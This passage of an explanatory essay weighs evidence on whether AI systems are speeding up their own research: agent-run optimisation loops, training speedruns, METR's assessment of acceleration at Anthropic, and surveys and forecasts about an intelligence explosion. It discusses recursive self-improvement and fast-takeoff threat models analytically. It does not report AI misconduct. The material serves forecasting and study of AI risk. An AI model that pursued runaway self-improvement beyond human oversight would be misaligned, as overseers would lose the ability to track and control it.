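So about one change in 35 was worth keeping, and each of those contributed roughly half a percent. If the agent kept up this pace and the gains never shrank or overlapped, a thousandfold gain would take a little over a thousand successful changes, or about four months. Progress would then come from many small tested advances, as the sceptics predict, but at a speed few of them expect. Two days are too short to tell whether the gains would shrink.

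Karpathy's program *nanochat* trains a model as good as GPT-2, and its page lists the fastest training times so far. On 4 March 2026, a switch to a different collection of training text cut the record from 2.76 hours to 2.02. This one change, credited to Karpathy and one other contributor, saved 27 percent, compared with 11 percent for all 20 of the agent's changes combined.

The method has also worked outside AI. Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, used a variant of it on Liquid, a program for building web pages that he had created in 2005. People had already maintained Liquid for twenty years, but Willison (2026) reports that the variant still found dozens of small optimisations, which together made the program's main work 53 percent faster.

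To track progress in this kind of work, Anthropic asks successive Claude models to speed up code that trains a small AI model. They achieved a speed-up of about threefold in May 2025 and 52-fold in April 2026. This is evidence against the expectation that AI research skills would improve slowly.

But code can become 52 times faster only if it starts out at less than 2 percent of the best possible speed. Companies have already spent years tuning the code that trains their largest models, so it is unlikely to contain much waste of that kind. Each model in the test also starts from the same code, and its faster version isn't used to train the next model, so the gains don't build on each other. The result measures how good Claude has become at optimising programs, not how much Anthropic's research has sped up.

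### What people and agents contributed to the same task

METR (2026) studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. The average gain was about 4.6 percent per record.

The METR researcher used Claude Code to help classify every record by how original the idea was. Changes in the two least original categories, such as adjusting a setting or adopting a new software library, produced about a 21-fold speed-up, leaving only about 1.5-fold for more original ideas. Most of the progress also came from outside the contest, with imported techniques contributing a 6.7-fold speed-up and ideas invented during the contest only 1.6-fold.

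This supports the view that progress consists of many small tested changes, but a contest like this may understate the value of major insights. Gundlach and colleagues found that the most important improvements help more at larger scales, and the speedrun fixes the size of the model. Its one clear breakthrough was Muon, a new rule for adjusting a model's weights during training. Developers later used Muon in Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, which are thousands of times larger, so at least some discoveries from tests on small models carry over to large ones.

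Four of the records credit an AI system along with a person. All four were real improvements, and one came from noticing that a setting had not taken effect in the compiled code for months. None of them involved a deep idea. METR warns against drawing strong conclusions from this, because recent human records look similar, and nobody has said how many failed attempts came before the four successes or how much the people guided the agents.

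Prime Intellect, an AI company, has published a much larger set of attempts. It let agents work by themselves on a version of the contest where the model, data and architecture were fixed, and they completed about 10,000 training runs. The agents were very good at adjusting settings and combining existing methods, but they struggled to come up with new ideas and needed new records from human contestants to keep improving. One agent kept stopping, and another sometimes spent hours on the same few settings.

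These are signs of the levelling off that autoresearch ran too briefly to show. The agents used existing ideas well but added few new ones. If that remains true of better models, a closed loop would quickly run out of ideas and then improve only as fast as new ones came from outside.

### The price of a test

The systems that made the most progress had cheap tests with clear results. A five-minute training run costs 25 cents at *nanochat*'s price of about $3 per chip per hour. Testing a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine costs about $5 on 60 Polyglot tasks and about $350 on 60 SWE-bench tasks. One SWE-bench run cost $22,000, enough for about 60 of these SWE-bench tests, 4,400 of the Polyglot tests, or 88,000 five-minute training runs, not counting the cost of the agent that proposes the changes.

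Loops without an outside test have done much worse. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, who proposed the introspection threshold, review several such loops. In Self-Refine, a model criticises and revises its own answers, but the gains level off after a few rounds. Other researchers found that models without outside feedback often fail to correct their reasoning and sometimes make it worse. Much of this evidence comes from 2023 and 2024 models, and later models may judge their own work better.

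These results don't prove that self-improvement requires testing, because researchers built the systems to test every change. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky could say that a much more intelligent program would need only a few tests. But the experiments do show that current models still need a great many. Even on a small and familiar problem, Karpathy's agent was wrong roughly 34 times out of 35.

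People also chose the score that each of these systems had to improve. An agent that makes training faster doesn't have to decide whether speed is the right goal, whether the test measures anything important, or when to give up on a line of research. Researchers make such decisions constantly, and no score on a fixed task can show whether an AI makes them well.

### Research without a fixed score

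Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other concerned how to detect when a certain kind of model is given data that differ from its training data. An agent worked on each question without seeing the paper, and one of the paper's authors then graded the agent's work as a conference reviewer would.

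The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use, additional money for chips, and internet access. They did all the engineering themselves, except for one software fault that the researchers had to fix. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Before the study, nine of the eleven colleagues who made a prediction expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

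The reviewers gave the papers a 2 and a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. They found the first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but the agents tested those hypotheses on small or artificial datasets and abandoned them too soon. One agent had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods, but settled on the first after five hours. The other tried six approaches and dropped all of them within 14 hours. It spent most of its remaining time arguing that no solution of that kind could exist, a conclusion its reviewer called "a huge leap".

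More computing power would probably not have helped much, because both agents finished with over half of their model budget unspent. Other AI systems also reviewed their drafts and pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than starting again.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold, in case the first scaffold had caused the earlier problems. This agent found better data, but it made most of the same mistakes and used up its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. The researchers had earlier asked a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, to improve the first scaffold after reading the records of failed trial runs. It made sweeping changes based on a single example, and none seemed to fix the main problems. The Darwin Gödel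 Machine had succeeded at a similar job, but unlike Fable 5, it could test each change on dozens of tasks and discard those that failed.

The study tested agents on only two questions, so the results cannot show how often agents would succeed at easier ones, or how soon better models will do well. Its design may also have counted against the agents. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months answering the same questions in their own way. Some of the researchers who ran the study say they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They could not use Anthropic's strongest model for the research because Anthropic had limited its abilities in this area.

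Other AI-written papers have done better with reviewers who did not know that AI had written them. The company Sakana submitted three to a workshop in 2025, and one scored high enough for acceptance. Another company, Intology, reported that a major language conference had accepted a paper by its system, with people helping to prepare the manuscript. But conference reviewing is unreliable. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. Producing many papers is also cheap. If each had a 10 percent chance of acceptance, a company that submitted ten would have a 65 percent chance of at least one success.

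It is also unclear how much AI progress depends on research of this kind. Some of the gains described above came from adjusting settings and adopting existing methods, which agents already do well. Agents' poor judgement about research questions may not hold them back for long if such work is enough to produce much more capable models, but it may hold them back a great deal if progress also requires inventing an architecture as important as the transformer, or noticing that everyone is balancing model size and training text wrongly.

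Much could depend on whether AI systems can learn to judge research reliably. If they can, developers could train models on those judgements, as they now train them on programming tasks, and open-ended research would become more like work whose results are easy to check. In the main experiments, the agents' built-in AI reviewer never recommended accepting a draft, which agrees with the human verdicts. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. Testing whether it can recognise good research would require giving it good papers.

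## Evidence from inside AI companies

Researchers at AI companies already use models to build the next models. The most detailed outside study of how much this helps is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, a small team examined Anthropic's internal data and held about 15 interviews to find out whether the company's progress had sped up, and why. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They considered this estimate very uncertain, and would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

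Anthropic let METR see benchmark scores for unreleased models and records of how efficient its training had become. In exchange, Anthropic could remove any non-public information before publication, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement more than usual. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment for the work, although it used Anthropic's models for free.

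### How METR measured the pace

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that this score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as it did before.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated that a model gains about 6.5 points on Epoch's index when its training compute rises 2.7-fold. If Anthropic's index works similarly, a gain of 13 points a year is equivalent to using about seven times as much training compute, and doubling that gain to 26 points is equivalent to using more than fifty times as much.

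METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, so something else must explain the faster progress. Suppose growth in training compute had supplied half of the earlier progress, and better methods and data the other half. If compute kept growing at its old rate, it would still contribute 0.5 times the old pace of progress. Methods and data would have to contribute the other 1.4 to reach 1.9 times the old pace, so they would be improving 2.8 times as fast as before. METR had thought a marked acceleration unlikely without a large increase in some other input, because research gives diminishing returns.

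The estimate depends a good deal on how the team did the analysis.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (1.5–2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement about Anthropic | about 2 times (1.3–3) |

The range in the first row is a 95 percent confidence interval. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that it reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. The second row shows the results when the team changes its assumptions, such as how difficulty is distributed among the benchmark tasks. Most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well, so the public benchmark data alone are consistent with anything from almost no acceleration to nearly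 a tripling.

Bot Mutiny reports two possible causes for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, in which case the comparison partly reflects how companies prepare for tests.

Totals for the whole industry can also speed up when no company does. Todd (2026) gives an example in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* The combined revenue of the leading companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue grew three- to fourfold a year throughout, and Anthropic's about tenfold. Combined growth accelerated because Anthropic became a larger part of the total. The best benchmark score in the industry could likewise start rising faster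 when a company with a steeper trend takes the lead. METR's main analysis avoids this problem because it follows one company.

If Anthropic's progress made one large jump rather than changing speed, the next year's progress could return to the old rate. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi acknowledges that someone who looked only at released models could argue for a jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged trend. Newer unreleased models make that argument harder to defend. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic had put the acceleration at 1.7 times in its documentation for the model Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure is higher because it includes these newer models.

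The score also covers only some kinds of ability. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warned the acceleration might apply only to tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and not to "messy" tasks that are harder to define. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did all their own engineering but gave up on good hypotheses too soon, and scores on a benchmark of well-specified tasks could rise quickly without any improvement in that sort of judgement. METR did not test the unreleased models itself, so it has no independent measurement of how they handle messy tasks.

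### How much of the acceleration came from AI

A company that uses AI may be progressing faster for other reasons. METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, and AI's contribution grew afterwards. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one said hiring was probably the largest factor.

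The 80 percent is AI's share of the increase in speed, not of all progress. If Anthropic's pace went from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 80 percent of the increase, the company would still move at 1.2 times its old pace without AI. AI would then account for 0.8 of the present pace of 2, or 40 percent.

Tadepalli, whose model divides research into tasks that complement each other, objected in late November that growth in computing for experiments brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. Even if the training runs for finished models grew no faster than before, Anthropic might have been buying many more chips to test ideas, and those chips would have sped up research whether people or AI proposed the ideas.

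A small model with invented numbers shows how the share could fall that low. Let the pace of research depend equally on labour, *L*, and experimental compute, *K*:

pace = √(*L* × *K*)

Both start at 1, and the model counts only growth beyond what the company already needed to maintain its old pace as ideas got harder to find. If *K* rises to 2.25 and labour does not change, the pace rises to 1.5. To reach a pace of 2, labour must also rise, to about 1.78. On a logarithmic scale, the chips then account for 58 percent of the doubling and labour for 42 percent. AI's share would be below half even if it supplied all the additional labour, and smaller if new employees supplied some of it.

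Anthropic probably could afford such an increase. Todd points out that more revenue means more money for compute, and the company's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year. But research computing could explain an acceleration only if it grew faster than before, and rapid growth alone doesn't show that it did. Anthropic redacted the details about bottlenecks that METR saw, so outsiders cannot put real numbers into the model.

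The credit also can't be divided neatly between labour and chips. In the example, the pace would fall from 2 to 1.5 if Anthropic lost only the additional labour, and to 1.33 if it lost only the additional chips. Each is worth more when the company has the other, since a person with no time to set up an experiment can't use an idle chip.

Some research computing is AI labour, because AI agents run on chips. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Anthropic had more than 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August. Counting the chips that run these agents as computing rather than AI labour would understate AI's contribution, and counting the chips used for experiments as AI labour would overstate it.

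If Tadepalli is right, the sceptics' concern about testing becomes more important, because much of the acceleration would have come from chips, which AI research cannot create for itself. Anthropic would have to increase its chip supply faster and faster to get the same effect again. If METR's guess is right, more and better research labour has already sped up progress considerably without a matching surge in chips. That would suggest that labour and chips are better substitutes than the more pessimistic estimate by Whitfill and Wu implied.

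### What the companies report about themselves

Anthropic also estimates that the share of its AI research led by Claude rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August, according to Mint's *Anthropic Reveals How Claude Leads 26% Of Its R&D Work*. Claude "leads" a task if it can complete most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* reports that Claude does at least large parts of the work in more than 90 percent of Anthropic's AI research, but that Anthropic found no measured portion in which it works fully autonomously. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings.

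The 26 percent could not double the pace of research alone. Suppose it refers to working time, and the tasks Claude leads no longer take people any time. If everything else went at its old pace, research would be 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. To reach a doubling, AI would also have to speed up much of the remaining work. This is consistent with what staff told METR, that most of the acceleration comes from AI assisting people, not from work it does alone.

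In September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had still needed human intervention. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that OpenAI's next target is an AI researcher by March 2028, and that the company describes its progress towards this as strong.

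Employees' estimates are much higher than METR's. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October. The Indian Express reports that this was double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence because staff put little effort into them.

Even if the answers were accurate, the company's models would not necessarily be improving 12 times as fast. Under the earlier bottleneck formula, if about 45 percent of the original time went to work that did not speed up, making the rest 12 times as fast would only double the overall pace. Waiting for training runs could account for much of that 45 percent. The polls might also be wrong, and the formula can't show which explanation is correct.

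Counts of code have a similar weakness. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that each engineer at the company contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued that the figure still implies that each researcher's total output more than doubled, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagreed with him.

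Eight times as much code could mean only about twice as much output because researchers also do other work. In one standard economic model, output is proportional to the amount of code raised to the power of coding's share of the job. If that share is a third, eight times as much code doubles output, because the cube root of 8 is 2. If the share is a fifth, output rises only about 1.5-fold. If the company lacked the chips to test the additional ideas, its overall pace would rise by less than each researcher's output.

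A claim that AI makes staff several times as productive can also mean different things to different people. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold gain literally. Anthropic would have to value keeping its AI as much as having every technical employee work four times as fast without it, including in meetings, thinking and writing. The post describes a gain that large as very unlikely.

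A May 2026 review by METR (2026) found that the more formal survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions. Anthropic had also summarised a missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from automated research was very low, but relied on other evidence.

Not all of the company's public statements exaggerated the effect of AI. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. A private version gave a central estimate just below twofold and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, Brinsa writes. METR calculated a 1.97-fold speed-up from one of the indicators in the private version. It concluded that the public report understated the speed-up overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid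 slowdown calls, research group says*.

That difference matters because Anthropic uses such estimates to decide when its models need closer scrutiny. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

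### More experiments, not fewer

One Anthropic researcher told METR that trying out an idea used to take a day or two of programming, so people skipped some experiments. Brinsa reports that with AI's help, they try far more ideas. In this account, AI sped up research by making experiments easier to set up, but it did not remove the need for them, as it would if it could find good changes mostly by thinking.

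This is only one person's description, and present models are not far more intelligent than the people using them, so Yudkowsky could say it has little bearing on how many experiments a superintelligent designer would need. But it shows that AI can accelerate its own development before it has that kind of insight. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, but researchers described "signs of life" suggesting this could soon change.

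Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how many advances produced the acceleration. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". His statement suggests that Anthropic has methods other companies could copy, but these could be one important discovery or fifty small ones. McCandlish said Anthropic planned to publish an analysis of its pace within weeks.

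Researchers can also look for an acceleration in public records of discoveries. In an August 2026 study described in METR's *Notes*, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush examined such records in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms for signs that language models had increased the rate of discovery. Their approach doesn't depend on benchmark scores or employees' impressions, but it misses training methods that companies keep secret.

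METR's evidence also counts against the view that the need for experiments must keep progress slow. METR saw no sign that limits on algorithms, training compute, experimental compute or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident about this, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. A bottleneck can also slow progress without stopping it, and a 12-month forecast cannot rule out limits that appear later.

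Doubling the pace of research once would not produce a fast takeoff. In the earlier example of 200 tested advances at ten a year, it would shorten the wait from twenty years to ten. If the pace then doubled every year, with 20 advances in the first year, 40 in the second and 80 in the third, the field would finish in under three and a half years. That would require each improvement in the models to keep speeding up the research that follows. A single speedup cannot show that this will happen, and METR's public figures do not establish whether Anthropic has passed the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration.

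## What researchers and forecasters expect

The speed-up at Anthropic may or may not lead to further ones, and several groups have asked researchers and forecasters what they expect. The answers depend a good deal on who was asked and exactly how the question was worded.

### Surveys of published researchers

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports on two rounds, with 738 respondents in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. All respondents had recently published in leading AI venues.

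Some respondents rated how likely an argument much like Good's was to be broadly correct. According to the argument, if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI, and this feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. The median answer was "even chance (41-60%)" in both rounds, as it had been in 2016. According to the blog Slate Star Codex, 29 percent of those who answered in 2016 put the chance above 60 percent. The question included no counterargument, which may have made the idea seem more plausible.

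Respondents also estimated what would happen after "high-level machine intelligence", which AI Impacts defines as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The table gives the median answers for 2023.

| Event | Chance within 2 years | Chance within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Technological progress speeds up dramatically worldwide | 20% | 80% |
| AI becomes vastly better than humans at all professions | 10% | 60% |

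The second row comes closest to superintelligence. A fast takeoff would happen well within the two years, so these answers imply that it has at most about a 10 percent chance. The respondents still took superintelligence itself seriously. Their median for 30 years was 60 percent, up from 50 percent in 2016.

Between 2022 and 2023, researchers came to expect human-level AI much sooner, but they did not come to expect a faster takeoff afterwards. In 2022, their combined forecast gave an even chance of human-level AI by 2060, and a year later by 2047. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the date moved to 2042 in a fourth round, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026.

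All these figures are rough. AI Impacts says in its *FAQ* that it asks similar questions in several ways because wording affects the answers. In 2023, researchers who named the year when high-level machine intelligence would have a 50 percent chance of existing put it 17 years away. Those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. The forecast was 2047 for automating every task and 2116 for automating every occupation, although one could hardly happen long before the other.

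The sample is also a problem. Only about 10 percent of the 19,874 people invited to the fourth round replied. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face, who said that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Including more people from these two groups might have shifted the results in opposite directions.

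### The interviews with 25 experts

According to Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026), 23 of the 25 experts questioned in a 2025 survey thought an intelligence explosion could follow if AI took over AI research. The study itself supports a weaker claim. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) write that all but two participants were comfortable discussing an explosion, or at least speculating about one, as if it were the natural consequence of automating AI research. The two exceptions disliked the term. Sixteen transcripts contain technical doubts about explosive growth, though only two participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

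Field and colleagues held the interviews in August and September 2025. They invited 182 people, and the 25 who accepted included seven researchers at frontier companies, four who had left such companies, and nine academics. They found some participants by searching for papers with phrases such as "recursive self-improvement", and others through personal contacts and recommendations. This method works well for collecting people's reasons, but the numbers are weak evidence of what AI researchers in general think.

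The participants disagreed most about the path to automated AI research. Those at frontier companies mostly thought incremental improvements would be enough, while the academics more often saw fundamental obstacles that would take a conceptual breakthrough. In the older debate, a single decisive insight was a reason to expect a fast takeoff. In this group, the people who thought a breakthrough was missing were mostly doubters, and those who saw a clear path expected small steps.

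Fifteen participants distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate. One doctoral student argued that nobody can reliably tell in advance which idea will change the field. Two other participants said that producing ideas was easy but rejecting the bad ones was hard. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested also judged ideas badly, though their mistake was dropping reasonable ones too early.

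Each side had an explanation for the other's views. A former company researcher said that people in the laboratories had watched one sceptical argument after another fail. Other participants said that the companies attract believers and need to impress investors. One academic said that anyone who raised the subject at a university risked looking like a crackpot. These pressures are probably all real, so where participants work is poor evidence of whether they are right.

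### A forecast of threefold acceleration

In August 2025, METR (2025) published a pilot survey it had run with the Forecasting Research Institute. The participants were eight people with AI forecasting experience and ten "superforecasters", who have outstanding records in general forecasting contests. They estimated the chance that AI progress would triple in speed before 2029.

The survey measured progress by effective compute, which combines gains from more chips and better algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one, and its algorithms need half as much computing power for the same performance, effective compute has risen fourfold. The pace of progress counted as tripling if effective compute rose by as large a factor in some two-year period as it did in the six years from 2018 through 2023. For example, if it rose tenfold a year in those six years, it would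 have to rise a thousandfold a year for two years.

The median expert gave this a 20 percent chance and the median superforecaster 8 percent. Both groups thought that a surge in the supply of chips was unlikely, and that any acceleration would most probably come from post-training. The participants then forecast again, assuming that AI had beaten human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18 percent and the experts' to 20.5 percent, so both groups still thought a tripling unlikely. This suggests that the groups had differed mostly because the superforecasters were more doubtful that AI would become that good.

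The experts did think a tripling was more likely than not under the stronger assumption that a panel of specialists agreed AI could replace human researchers, though some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

These forecasts are still open, because a two-year period that begins in January 2027 would count. METR's later estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled falls well short of the forecast event, since it covers one company, about a year, and only well-specified tasks. It also compares the present with 2024 and 2025 instead of the years from 2018. Still, a doubling so soon after the survey fits the experts' 20 percent a little better than the superforecasters' 8 percent. METR treats the survey results as only suggestive, because there were so few participants and some of their answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

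### The warning of September 2026

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) is the most prominent recent statement. Its 22 authors include Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They wrote for themselves and not for their employers, according to Qubit's *Kezelhetetlen intelligenciarobbanásra figyelmeztetnek a világ vezető AI-kutatói* (2026).

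Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. They focus on software because a company can use a better model for research almost immediately, whereas new chips take years. In their account, AI systems enlarge the research workforce, which then produces better AI systems, and the speed-ups compound.

The best-known current warning about superintelligence agrees with the sceptics that AI would need many advances and experiments to get there, but differs on speed. It describes software advances that include better data, algorithms, code and management, and does not rely on a single insight. It also includes new paradigms, though its argument would work without them. In its account, AI agents do not rely on reasoning alone, but rapidly test changes and keep those that help.

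They estimate the size of the workforce from OpenAI's chips, which can generate about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, a day. A model uses roughly 500,000 tokens on work that takes a person a day, so the chips could do the work of about 20 million researchers. With a tenfold margin of error either way, the range is 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems will need no more computing power to run than current ones, and running that many would leave no chips to serve OpenAI's customers.

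They also calculate how fast progress could speed up once AI does all the research. They use the growth equation that economists apply to AI, with *λ* = 1.40 and *β* = 1.01, the averages of Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three fields. In this calculation, the first doubling of efficiency takes 4.5 months, as it does now, and each later doubling takes 76 percent as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as today.

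The value of *λ* is surprisingly high. It means that doubling the number of researchers would make progress about 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to reconcile with the authors' remark that additional researchers may duplicate each other's work. If *λ* were 1 and the returns to research, *r*, stayed the same, their method would give about 23 months. That is slower but hardly reassuring, so the result depends much more on any shortage of chips or data, which the calculation leaves out.

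Chan and colleagues call the evidence on experimental compute mixed and say they have no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow progress. They also warn that past estimates of *r* could be too high or too low, partly because computing power grew along with research. They believe AI's productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed for an explosion but are probably getting close.

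The 22 signatures add less weight than 22 independent forecasts would. The signatories agreed on a single text that describes an explosion as possible and serious but gives no probability, and the text relies on earlier papers that some of them wrote.

Sceptics drew different conclusions from much the same evidence in 2026. Ramez Naam also thinks that the feedback loop is too weak to sustain itself today, but he calculated that it would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Toner, Beers and colleagues on a workshop about automated AI research, describes a similar split. Some observers see the growing use of AI in research as a step towards full automation, and others as a mundane extension of existing software.

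### How forecasts for 2026 turned out

Several informed people expected less acceleration than METR later reported, and METR's own team had not expected much. thezvi writes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, while METR estimated about 2 times for Anthropic.

This figure is second-hand, and how wrong it was depends on what Greenblatt meant by a speed-up. METR's estimate includes every cause of faster progress. If he meant only the effect of AI, his forecast should be compared with a lower number. METR guesses that Anthropic would still move at 1.2 times its old pace without AI, which makes AI's own contribution a factor of about 1.7, still well above his range. But if Tadepalli is right that AI's share is below half (measured on a logarithmic scale), the factor falls below about 1.4, and the forecast may have been only slightly low. The forecast would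 also be compatible with the bottom of METR's range for the total speed-up, 1.3.

*AI 2027*, a much bolder forecast published in April 2025, has done better so far. It describes a scenario in which AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence during 2027, mainly by automating AI research. Based on METR's result, thezvi judges that actual progress is several months ahead of the scenario. However, the scenario's most dramatic events are still in the future, and it could be right about the early stages but wrong about the later ones.

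Some forecasts have since become more extreme. thezvi quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. The extrapolation is based on a trend covering only a few months, and the remaining tasks may be the hardest for AI. Croxton (2026) reported in November, in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, that some experts thought superintelligence might arrive as soon as the following year.

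A good record on near-term questions does not show who is right about a takeoff. In *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, Epoch AI checked predictions for 2025. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 were slightly less accurate than those who expected it later, but the difference was not statistically significant. People can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree completely about what happens once AI does the research.

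### One breakthrough or many

Most of these questions are about dates and speeds. Researchers could give the same answer to the AI Impacts question about an intelligence explosion, or to METR's question about a tripling, whether they expect one decisive discovery or many small ones.

From 1 to 9 October 2026, the publication Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers who had published or contributed to work on AI, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching a well-educated person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Of the researchers, 52.4 percent said AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4 percent thought present methods were sufficient, and 26.2 percent thought they might be.

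Some researchers who thought a breakthrough was needed did not expect a long wait. In the same survey, 66 percent said that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years. Since 52.4 and 66 add up to 118.4, at least 18 percent of the researchers must have given both answers.

The respondents also disagreed about whether AI can already improve itself recursively. About 26 percent said it could, 21 percent expected this within two years, and 35 percent thought it would take between three and 25 years. Some of the disagreement is probably about the term's meaning, since the definition required only "reduced" human involvement, and people can differ over how much remains.

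Even the answer about a breakthrough doesn't show how many advances would be needed. People would choose it whether they think one discovery would be enough or that hundreds of smaller improvements would have to follow. The answer also concerns AGI, not superintelligence, and doesn't indicate whether an AI could make the discovery by reasoning or would have to run experiments.
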